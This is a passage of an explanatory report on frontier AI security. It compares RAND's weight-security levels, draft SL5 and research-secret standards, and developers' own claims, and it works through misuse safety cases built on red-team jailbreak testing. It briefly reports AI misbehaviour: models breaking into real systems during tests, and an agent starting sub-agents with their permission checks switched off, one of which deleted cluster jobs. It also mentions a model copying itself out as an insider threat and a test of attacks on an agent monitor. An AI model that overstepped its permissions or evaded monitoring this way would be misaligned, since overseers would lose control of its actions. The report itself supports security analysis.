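|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
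| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Tern searches for flaws and protects its communications so well that an OC4 operation has only a 5% chance of succeeding with either of the first two attacks. But Tern screens job applicants no better than an average company, so the third attack keeps its score of 3, or about a 50% chance. If the three attacks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5), or about 55%.

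Tern would gain little from strengthening its best defenses further. Halving the first two risks again would lower the total risk only to 52%, while cutting the hiring risk to 5% would lower it to 14%. The average risk across the three vectors is 20%, the top of the range that RAND treats as infeasible, but this average is misleading because an attacker can choose the weakest route.

The same gap matters little at SL3, because gangs score only 1 for getting an agent hired. Tern could therefore be at SL3 with the same defences that fall short of SL4.

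Tern's security may be somewhat better than the example suggests, because a planted employee still has to get the weights out. If Tern's other layers work even against trusted staff, for instance because nobody can copy the file and every export needs a second person's approval, the agent may fail to steal them. This is why the higher levels call for several independent layers. But layers that depend on staff being honest all fail when one of the staff is a spy. RAND likewise concludes, in general terms, that investing in defenses against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another.

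### What "likely thwart" means

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" the attackers matched to its level, but gives no figure for "likely". At SL2 and SL4, this applies only to "most" of their operations. SL5 requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations in its class. The highest level therefore has the weakest assurance, which is reasonable given who the attackers are.

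The definition of SL4 gives no figure, so a reader can't tell how many attacks a site should survive. A site that stops nine in ten OC4 operations seems to meet the definition. But if the attempts are independent, the site is slightly more likely than not to fail at least once in seven attempts. Leading states spread their hundred or more operations a year over many targets, but a leading AI company could easily attract seven of them.

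In 2024, RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It judged that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes no measures that require novel research, but several still needed development, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies to implement them all.

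To reach SL4, companies would have to give up significant productivity and convenience, and might have to change how they set up data centres, though RAND did not call this level impossible. SL4 also depends on confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even while processing it. This technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued only over details at SL3, but they were far apart on SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A claim to be at SL2 or SL3 therefore has a much more settled meaning than a claim to be at SL4.

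Model weights may be easier to protect at a site that only runs finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes such a site, with strict partitions, one-way data links and formally verified rules for passing data between the parts. The paper says developers could build one now with proven technology. Because the site would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, the paper recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and it would be a poor fit for a commercial chatbot.

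### Controls installed or attackers stopped

RAND gives each security level both a definition and a benchmark. SL3 is defined as a system that will probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, and its benchmark is a list of controls. RAND intended the definition to take precedence, and accepts that a company may meet it with somewhat different measures. It recommends using the benchmark to check whether a company consistently falls short of what experts would expect.

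If a company's controls suggest a different security level from the one it meets by definition, the definition should decide. This typically happens when someone forgets a copy of the weights. Every SL3 control on the main storage system may work perfectly, but the company isn't at SL3 if a copy sits on a less protected server. A company that lacks a few of the controls but would still stop the criminal gang in SL3's definition is at SL3, though it will have trouble convincing others.

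Security outcomes are hard to check. A company that has seen no theft may have good security, may not have attracted a serious attacker, or may have lost its weights without noticing. States could steal weights unnoticed, since most of their long-running intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. A good team of hired attackers can imitate ten professionals working for several months, but no company can hire a thousand specialists with decades of secret access to test its defenses. A claim about outcomes can therefore rest partly on tests at SL3, but at SL5 it has to rest almost entirely on controls and expert opinion.

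The link between security controls and outcomes rests on judgment and is not well established. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and the report describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion. The numbers are rough, and the report gives the number of vectors open only to states as eight in one place, about a dozen in another, and nine in its table of scores. Of the 32 experts, 14 worked at leading AI companies and another four had done so before. They knew the systems well, but many of them worked for the companies that would have to pay for the security measures.

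RAND gives several reasons its scores may be too low. The experts probably didn't know of every attack method. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about never became public. States also reuse tools they have already paid for, so an attack costs them less than its market price suggests. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is foreign, but some companies also have to worry about their own country's intelligence services.

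The scale can still be useful, since informed judgment is the best evidence available for many of these questions. But the researchers called the benchmarks preliminary, expected to correct them, and wrote that they were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". No body certifies that a company has reached a level. A company that claims a level should say whether it means that it has installed the benchmark's controls or that it believes it would stop the attackers, and give its evidence for that claim.

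### A standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first attempt to turn one of the levels into a standard, and it addresses SL5, the hardest to reach. Version 0.1 was published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

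It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many of the controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. One, for instance, limits unescorted entry to a site to people with a qualification that the organisation chooses. The overlay sets this qualification as the highest of five staff clearance levels and adds that two people with that clearance must be present at all times.

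An inspector could check that rule, and several others, in an afternoon. For example, every network link between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, and the racks that hold the most sensitive systems must reduce the power of electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. RAND's benchmark lists many of its measures as short labels, so the draft makes SL5 controls considerably easier to check in the areas it covers.

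The draft treats the limit on outgoing data as the last line of defence but gives no figure. Companies set their own limit so that theft would be infeasible "within acceptable time scales". They must also screen all outside data for content designed to corrupt their models, although Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The draft tells companies to isolate incoming data and invest in research.

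An inspector also needs some independence, and the draft provides little. It adapts US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, but has the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the site. Without an outside inspector, a company would again be assessing its own security, although against more detailed criteria.

Even a company that followed the whole draft might not stop an OC5 attacker. Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against states. They also point to hardware gaps. For example, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and commercial chipmakers do not claim that their chips can withstand physical attack.

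The draft also changes what "SL5" covers, so two companies could both claim the level, one under each document, and mean quite different things. RAND's level concerns the theft of weights. The draft also covers research secrets, the data going into and out of models, and sabotage. It bans all connections to outside networks, so a company could not run a public chatbot inside the protected system, whereas RAND's benchmark exempts weights in production use from complete isolation. The draft is mainly meant for a company close to automating AI research, whose best model is worth more for internal use than for sale.

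### Levels for research secrets

Protecting a model's weights is of limited use if a rival can steal the methods behind them and train its own model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended RAND's scale to cover such methods, which include training techniques, model designs and ways of getting more out of a finished model. They estimate that better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about half every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one model that works immediately, a stolen method can't be run, but a thief with enough chips and engineers can use it to improve every later model.

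The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, cover research secrets and use the same attacker classes as the levels for weights. To reach one, a company first needs a suitable level of weight security and then adds further measures. A company might reasonably hold its weights at SL4 and its research secrets at ISL2 if it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights. An adequacy rating that mentions only weight security therefore doesn't show how well the company protects its research secrets.

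Methods are harder to protect than weights, mainly because they are small. A limit on outgoing data can stop a two-terabyte file from leaving, but some valuable ideas can be passed on in one conversation. After consulting 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 attack vectors. Six are specific to research secrets, including former employees, people who draw information out of staff in conversation, and people who read a researcher's screen over their shoulder. The experts judged several vectors, such as exposed passwords and former employees, feasible even for amateurs because they rely on the defender's mistakes.

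The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people know the whole of anything important. At ISL3 this means formally classifying information and separating networks, which an ordinary company could manage. At ISL4 and ISL5 the measures include shielded, isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These would change how a research company works, and some may be impossible without government help.

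These levels are at least as hard to check as the ones for weights, and in one respect harder. An inspector can confirm that a company has divided up its information and trained its staff, but nobody can count how many people have heard an idea. Weights are a known file in known places, so a company can count the copies and monitor the ways they could be taken out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what protection a given secret would probably need against a given attacker. They don't offer their benchmarks as a compliance regime either, and they leave each company to decide which of its secrets deserve that protection.

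### Attackers who use AI

RAND classes attackers by the people, time and money they have, and AI changes how much they can achieve with each. In 2024, RAND marked seven attack vectors as likely to change very quickly: social engineering (tricking staff into giving access), password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the class definitions unchanged in 2026.

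The definitions can still apply when AI agents do some of an attacker's work, because each describes operations "comparable to" a certain number of people with certain skills. One person whose AI agents do the work of ten professionals for several months belongs in OC3. But the list of typical members goes out of date, since hobbyists may no longer belong in OC1, and scores based on what each kind of attacker could do in 2024 become less reliable. Over time, having the controls listed for a level becomes a weaker sign that a company can stop the attackers that level is meant to stop. A company can keep every SL3 control from the 2024 benchmark working properly while the number of people able to get past them grows.

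AI probably narrows the gaps between the lower attacker classes more than those between the upper ones. It can supply expertise and labour, but not legal cover, the power to tap a country's phone network, or access that a spy agency has built up over decades. The gap between OC3 and OC4 depends heavily on those three advantages, so AI should narrow it less than the gaps below it.

Insiders are the harder case. RAND put them in the same class as gangs because it expected their greater access to be offset by much less skill and money. But an employee with a strong AI model has the access and much of the skill too. An AI system that works inside the company might also have both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal coding assistants could reveal secrets to staff who aren't authorized to see them. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of the company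 as a kind of insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specifically against it.

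## How developers rate their own weight security

No outside body certifies that a company has reached a RAND level, so developers describe how they protect their weights in their own terms. Some name a RAND level, some list controls, and some name the attackers they expect to stop. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and risk reports, OpenAI's 2025 framework, the September 2025 version of Google's framework, and xAI's 2025 framework.

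| Company and threshold | Security asked for | RAND level named | Attackers left out | What the company says it has achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: existing chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 security | None | State programmes that target the company, about ten groups with state-level resources, insiders with access to systems that handle the weights | Protection against most non-state attackers |
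| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | At least ASL-3 for itself, more for the industry as a whole | Roughly SL4, as advice to the industry | Under its own plan, possibly the same as above | No protection promised against states that use new methods |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Security research and close monitoring for itself, more for the industry | Roughly SL4, as advice to the industry | The advice covers leading states and insiders with full access | As above |
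| OpenAI: High capability | A list of practices, such as multi-factor login and outside audits | None | None named | It has released models it treats as High, so it presumably considers its security sufficient |
| OpenAI: Critical capability | Not yet specified, and development must stop until it is | None | None named | Nothing yet |
| Google: weapons and cyberattacks | Controls in line with the RAND level | SL2 | Criminal syndicates, insiders, states | Not stated in the framework |
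| Google: speeding up, then automating, AI research | Controls in line with the RAND level | SL3, then SL4 | At SL3, leading states; at SL4, their top-priority operations | Not stated in the framework |
| xAI | General security standards | None | States | Enough security to stop a motivated non-state attacker |

Google's requirements are the easiest to compare because each comes with a RAND level. For a model that helps make weapons, Google asked for SL2, which is not designed to stop criminal gangs or insiders. That is less protection than Anthropic requires. OpenAI lists what an auditor should look for, but does not say which attackers it thinks it can keep out.

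Anthropic has published enough about its weight security for outsiders to follow how its claims have changed since 2025.

### The ASL-3 controls

To meet its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic has to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers include hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, and state hackers running broad campaigns that don't specifically target the company. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4, mentions more than 100 new controls and describes a few of them.

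The most unusual measure is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, similar to the one that divided RAND's experts. It works only if the security team notices the unusual traffic before the transfer ends. If the limit allows a model to be copied out in just over two days, a thief who starts on a Friday evening may finish by Monday. Anthropic gave no figure for its limits. It called them "preliminary" and expected that "over time" they would become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, which suggests that they were not that low when ASL-3 took effect. Anthropic also applies the limits in the network, whereas RAND's benchmark for SL4 calls for limits in hardware.

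An Anthropic employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Staff laptops can run only approved software, though Anthropic claims only that this blocks "less sophisticated malware". Changes to the most sensitive code need cryptographic signatures and sometimes extra reviews, and Claude helps staff review the routine changes.

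Anthropic had also expected to need 5–10% of its employees on security, and it reported 5.2%. This barely meets the target, and staffing measures effort more than protection. The report is more revealing near the end, where the company lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. A thief will look for exceptions, even in controls that may otherwise be good, and a count of 100 controls does not show how many exceptions exist.

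### The insider amendment

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its security had to stop. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The amendment excluded all employees working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders".

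The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. It covers anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A skilled hacker in the sales department without such access would not count. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" in its policy log. Whether it was minor depends on how many employees have this access, and Anthropic gave no number.

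Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). For weapons that amateurs might build, the company worries about many people getting an unguarded model, which it thinks is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It adds that few employees could steal the weights, so theft by employees barely affects the risk. For the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, it worries mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

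The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, but the point about small numbers is weak. One employee who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic says it fears. The company also can't recall leaked weights the way it can fix a jailbreak. Anthropic's reasoning works better for an employee who sells a copy to a single buyer with no interest in weapons.

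The reasoning about automated research has a different weakness. ASL-3 security had to be sufficient until a model reached the next threshold, and by then the model might be speeding up AI research considerably. Even if the danger inside Anthropic came from sabotage, a careless or hostile competitor that stole the model would gain the same speedup.

Insiders are also hard to separate from the gangs that Anthropic still promises to stop, because a common way into a company is to take over an employee's account, which gives an outsider the employee's access. The hardware keys and the second person's approval should make a stolen account much less useful. They should also slow down a dishonest employee, since the people who need approval are the same people the amendment excluded. Anthropic therefore has controls against sophisticated insiders but doesn't claim that they are strong enough.

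The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic might not have met the old standard. The company may have met it with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or decided late that it required more than the model warranted. Anthropic also published the change, its reasons and a marked-up copy of the policy, which a company hoping to hide the amendment would not have done. An auditor's report from before 14 May that assessed Anthropic's security against the old wording could have settled whether the company met it.

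### Whether cloud companies are insiders

Anthropic's models also run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so people at those companies may count as insiders too. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a company's weight security is no better than that of the companies that supply its computers. Anthropic promised to stop corporate spies, but Habryka argued that if an executive at one of the three cloud companies approved a theft, that company's spies would have almost unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights.

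Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to all cloud environments and had made no exceptions. When Habryka asked whether those protections would hold even against a cloud company whose executives wanted the weights, Clinton pointed to the May amendment. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that this threat was out of scope. He doubted that executives would approve such a theft, at least at AI's current level, and said that the weapons risk required security against most opportunistic attackers.

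On this reading, some people at Amazon, Google and Microsoft are "insiders" at Anthropic. Habryka estimated that the excluded group would then include 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought that people inside Anthropic would outnumber those outside it. He had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights, but the policy refers to access to the systems that process them. Those groups can differ a lot, since a technician may be able to log in to a machine without having permission to open the weights on it. Karnofsky wrote that even after asking around he was "not sure" why Anthropic had chosen the wording.

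The theft Habryka described is unlikely. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%. More important for the rating, two people who knew the policy well, one of them a company employee, disagreed about whom the company had promised to stop. Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer version of the policy. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still defined sophisticated insiders by access to "systems that process model weights".

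A partner can also weaken security by accident. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models had internet access because of a misconfiguration in an outside organisation's test environment. These incidents did not involve stolen weights, but they show that a partner's configuration mistake can cause a developer to lose control of something important.

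### Why states are out of scope

Every version of Anthropic's ASL-3 security claim since 2025 has excluded determined state attackers, but the company's explanation has changed. In 2025, its reason was that it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully help such attackers do harm. In February 2026, it wrote that stopping them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In August, it said that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second risk report.

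In 2025, Anthropic explained that its standard assumed states had little to gain from stealing the model, so the company did not need to stop them. Its 2026 explanation implies that it could not stop them if it tried. Both can be true, but if states come to have more to gain, then even with no change to the standard's wording, Anthropic will have a model that they want and that is not protected against them.

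The exclusion still makes sense for the rating on existing weapons, which covers individuals and small teams, because an intelligence service that steals a model is unlikely to give it to them. But another thief could steal the service's copy, and Anthropic's standard requires an argument about what individuals could do with stolen weights as well as with Anthropic's products.

The February report is also a little inconsistent about state attackers. In one appendix, Anthropic excludes only state programmes that target it specifically, which implies that it should withstand states' mass campaigns. In another, it claims protection against "most non-state attackers" and makes no claim about state attackers. The two appendices therefore give different impressions of whether ASL-3 covers an ordinary state phishing campaign.

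In its *August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic says it expects the theft of model weights to become harder to prevent, for three reasons. It is adding computers from many suppliers, some with less mature security than others. Models are improving faster than defences. Its other safeguards also make theft more attractive, because vetting customers more strictly and making models harder to copy from their answers leaves fewer other ways to get an unguarded model.

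The models may also increase the number of attackers that ASL-3 does not cover. In both 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic estimated that about ten non-state groups could develop new attacks that exploit unknown software flaws. It then found in its tests that Claude Mythos 5 was a meaningful advance in hacking ability. If, for example, models like it let fifty more groups build such attacks, the number of groups ASL-3 excludes would rise from about ten to about sixty.

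### SL4 for the industry, ASL-3 for Anthropic

For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons, Anthropic advises developers to have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". For itself, it plans to apply protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. SL4 mainly adds protection against leading states, which ASL-3 leaves out. Anthropic also recommends SL4 to the industry for models that automate AI research, while its own plan is to pursue ambitious security projects and monitor its development work much more closely.

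This gap became more pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. By its own advice, a developer in that position would probably need something like SL4. Three months earlier, it had said that neither it nor anyone else could stop attacks by states using new methods. The right level under Anthropic's advice depends on which attackers are plausible and whether a credible safety regime binds them, but no such regime yet binds the leading states. Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced on 30 November, may give its security staff time to catch up, but it does not protect its existing models, because a thief can steal a model that only employees use.

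Feasibility is one of Anthropic's two main reasons for not committing on its own to SL4. In the post announcing the new policy, Anthropic warned that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". The quotation is a fair illustration of how hard the top of the scale is to reach, but a poor argument about SL4, which RAND described as costly and inconvenient but never as impossible.

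The other reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. For theft, the argument is that a thief who can't get one company's model will steal a similar one from a company with weaker security. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and a state has a 50% chance of stealing each. If the attempts are independent, the state gets at least one model 75% of the time. If one company cuts its own risk to 5%, the state still succeeds about 53% of the time. If both do, it succeeds about 10% of the time, so the second improvement lowers the state's chance by almost twice as much as the first. With five companies instead of two, a single company's improvement would lower the chance only from 97% to 94%.

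How much this excuses depends on whether the models are interchangeable. If one company is well ahead, a thief can't steal an equally good model elsewhere, so keeping that capability from thieves depends mostly on that company's security. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from general release because of its hacking ability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that thieves could easily get something as good elsewhere. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says they could, and considers GLM 5.3, a freely available model, equally capable. If that is right, securing Mythos 5 does little to stop people who want to hack, though security would still matter for any future model that is ahead.

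Williams and Freund, whose first reaction to the rewritten policy was "rather negative", noted that Anthropic had turned SL4 into a recommendation for the industry without lowering any protection it already had. The change therefore has not made the company's weights easier to steal, but if Anthropic fails to reach SL4, outsiders can now say only that it fell short of its own advice, not that it broke a promise.

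Anthropic publishes security goals for itself but does not treat them as firm commitments. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) plans to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, nearly eight months after the November filing. In May it delayed the first phase of its more experimental projects from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on those improvements. It also wrote that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". A year earlier, it had described its limits on outgoing data as a step towards such networks. RAND's benchmarks require isolated storage at SL4 and a completely isolated network at SL5, so if Anthropic's doubts are right, it may not be able to follow its own advice in time.

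### Controls, certificates and tests

The evidence for these claims varies a good deal in strength. A list of controls, such as the ten in each of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, is useful mainly for finding what is missing. It shows little about how well each control works, and Anthropic has become less open on this point. In February, it marked a redaction beside one of the ten, the rule requiring a second person's approval. In August, it redacted caveats on six without identifying which six. There are sound reasons to hide weaknesses from thieves, but readers now know that most of the listed controls have some limitation and can't tell whether the limitations are trivial.

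Certificates have an advantage over a company's own list because outsiders issue them. Anthropic holds several, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. A SOC 2 Type 2 auditor checks whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months, and an ISO 27001 auditor checks that the company has a proper system for finding and managing security risks. Both certificates are worth having, and a company that failed them would probably fail at SL2 as well. But thousands of ordinary businesses hold them too. Neither auditor has to find out whether ten skilled criminals could steal a particular file, and the certificates are almost no evidence that a company could stop a state from stealing it.

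Break-in tests are the most direct check on a developer's security claim, because the testers can prove it wrong by getting in. Anthropic says that it regularly hires expert testers, and that outside audits of its first ASL-3 design produced important suggestions for improvement. It has not published how far the testers got, how long they had or what they were allowed to try. Those details determine how much a test shows. For example, a test that gave two people a week would support a claim about opportunistic attackers but very little else.

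Anthropic has shown that it can disclose more than this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors AI agents inside the company. The staff member found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. Outsiders would learn more from a similar paragraph about attempts to steal the weights than from the list of ten controls, and Anthropic could write it without describing the weaknesses.

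### Why no known theft is weak evidence

Anthropic has disclosed no theft of model weights. This is reassuring about clumsy thieves, who tend to leave traces or boast, but much less so about skilled ones, who would probably go undetected whether they succeeded or failed.

A year without a reported theft can be much stronger evidence against theft by amateurs than against theft by a state. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that amateurs stole a company's weights in a given year and a 10% chance that a state did. Suppose also that the company would notice and report 90% of amateur thefts but only 20% of thefts by a state. If the company reports no theft that year, the chance that amateurs succeeded falls to about 1%, while the chance that a state succeeded falls only to about 8%.

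The 20% figure is a guess, but there are reasons to think the true number is low. RAND noted that most long-running state intrusions go undetected for years. A state that stole a model would also have no reason to reveal the theft, since it could run the copy on its own computers, out of the company's sight.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident that shows how easily activity inside a company can go unseen. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither Anthropic's logs nor its automated monitoring covered that employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs running on the cluster. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has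 no record that could confirm this.

Nobody stole anything in that case, and Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. But the company noticed only because the agent broke something, and a competent thief would copy the weights without breaking anything. The monitoring that failed was for AI agents, so the separate systems that monitor network traffic and access to the weights may be much better. Outsiders can't tell, because the company hasn't published how often those systems detect a simulated theft.

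In another incident, in April 2026, contractors at outside firms used a stolen key to access a restricted model for about two weeks. They could only ask it questions and never got the weights. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed off the contractors' route the same day, but the two weeks of access are better evidence of how well it detects breaches.

### Where the leading companies probably stand

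Based on these documents, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard falls roughly between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale. If Anthropic's claims are accurate, it can stop criminal syndicates, which is more than SL2 requires. But SL3 also requires a company to stop insiders, and Anthropic doesn't claim to stop those with the best access. Its security may be better in practice than it promises, since it has several of the controls in RAND's SL3 benchmark, including approval by a second person and outside testers.

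If Habryka is right that a cloud company's staff could take the weights, Anthropic might fail against some of the corporate spies it says it can stop. Karnofsky thought that people who can log in to the machines but have no permission to use the weights would find it quite difficult to get them out. Neither published a test, so the disagreement depends on how well each thinks the cloud companies separate their staff from their customers' data.

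For the other developers, the upper limit is clearer than the exact level. Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can stop states that use new methods implies that none has reached SL4. Anthropic has some interest in making its own gap look normal, and it can't inspect its rivals' systems. But the statement also admits a weakness in Anthropic's own security, and it fits what RAND found in 2024 about how much SL4 would cost. The SL5 Task Force likewise treats SL5 as a level companies might reach in 2028 or 2029. Google's 2025 requirements began at SL2, but setting a requirement is not evidence of meeting it. OpenAI named no level, so an outsider can only compare its listed practices with RAND's benchmarks, and many of those practices appear at SL1 and SL2 as well as at higher levels.

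## How developers rate safeguards against misuse

Anthropic has published more evidence about how well its safeguards resist misuse than about how well they resist theft, mainly because it pays outsiders to attack its misuse safeguards and reports some of the results. Developers can't rate a safeguard from test results alone. If a skilled tester needs 50 hours to get past a classifier, the classifier may or may not be adequate, depending on who the attackers are, how much help they need and how long they would keep trying.

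The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published five steps for judging whether safeguards are adequate. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent, describes them, tests them, keeps checking them after release, and argues that the evidence is sufficient. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the institute, worked through these steps for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

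### Measuring the effort

Clymer and colleagues start by describing the attacker as a novice who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. In their example, a hypothetical developer has a model that would significantly help this person if it had no safeguards. The developer therefore can't argue that the model is too weak to pose a serious risk, and has to show that its safeguards reduce the risk to that of a weaker model.

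The developer trains the model to refuse, checks users' identities, runs classifiers on requests and answers, and bans people who keep making suspicious requests. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains its defences on them every day. If a jailbreak on the black market becomes cheap enough for a novice to afford, the developer buys it.

To test the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask. Testers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). This gives a curve for each tester, showing how many requests they got the model to answer after a given amount of time.

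Bans complicate the measurement, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend their time opening new ones. The developer therefore lets them keep working, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds to their score the time needed to replace each account. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes three days, a tester who worked for ten hours and would have lost two accounts gets a score of six days and ten hours.

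Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the average novice, have at least as many resources, and earn large sums if they succeed. The testers should not own shares in the company, because that could give them a reason to want to fail.

### Turning effort into expected harm

If getting past the safeguards took either minutes or years, the developer could stop there. For anything in between, Clymer and colleagues propose an uplift model, which estimates how much the AI system adds to the harm that attackers would cause without it. The expected harm in a year is:

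R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for a world with the safeguarded model. The uplift is the difference. (In the formula for the world without the model, the paper prints the success curve for an unprotected model, but its definitions call for the curve without AI.)

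Safeguards enter the calculation by slowing attackers down. The developer takes the success curve for the unprotected model and moves each point on it to a later time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this equation, r is a number of requests, Q is the number a novice makes per day, and E(r), taken from the red team's results, is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. An attacker who makes 60 requests at two a day would need 30 days with the unprotected model. If the safeguards add 45 days, the attacker has the same chance of success after 75 days.

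Suppose that Tern, the invented company, finds that its safeguards triple the time attackers need. Someone willing to spend 180 days would then get only as far as they would have in 60 days with the unprotected model. Tern's experts guess the rest of the numbers:

| Attacker gives up after | Share of attackers | Chance of success without AI | With the unprotected model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
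| 60 days | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 180 days | 30% | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 540 days | 10% | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Weighted average | | 0.13% | 4.1% | 0.86% |

If there are ten attempts a year and each successful one kills 1,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 13 a year without AI, 410 with the unprotected model and 86 with the safeguarded one. The safeguards cut the model's contribution by about 82%, from 397 expected deaths a year to 73.

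More than half of the remaining 73 come from the most patient tenth of attackers. If that group made up a fifth of attackers, and the least patient group shrank to half of them, the model's contribution would rise to 112. Both sets of shares are guesses, because nobody can survey would-be terrorists. A company with a limit of 100 would be within it under the first guess and over it under the second, even with the same safeguards and test results.

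The developer also has to choose the limit, which Clymer and colleagues call T. They suggest converting the risk levels in the developer's framework into numbers, but don't propose a value for T. The uplift model therefore helps with the strength premise, but the developer has to supply the standard premise.

### Checking again after release

Once a model is public, far more people can look for ways around its safeguards than any red team could include. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the developer keep testing after release and let testers search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold T, the developer would have one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

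The one-month deadline for responding to a jailbreak was chosen arbitrarily but checked with a simulation. In the simulated example, someone finds a universal jailbreak and the safeguards stop working altogether. The risk takes three months to pass the limit, because even an attacker with unrestricted access needs time to finish a project. A developer that responds within one month therefore keeps the risk below the limit.

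The simulation assumes the jailbreak does not change how many people try to misuse the model. That seems optimistic for a public jailbreak, which could encourage people who had given up or never started. Clymer and colleagues also warn that a month would be too long if an attacker could cause large-scale harm within days of getting access, and leave such fast threats as an open problem.

### What the safety case rests on

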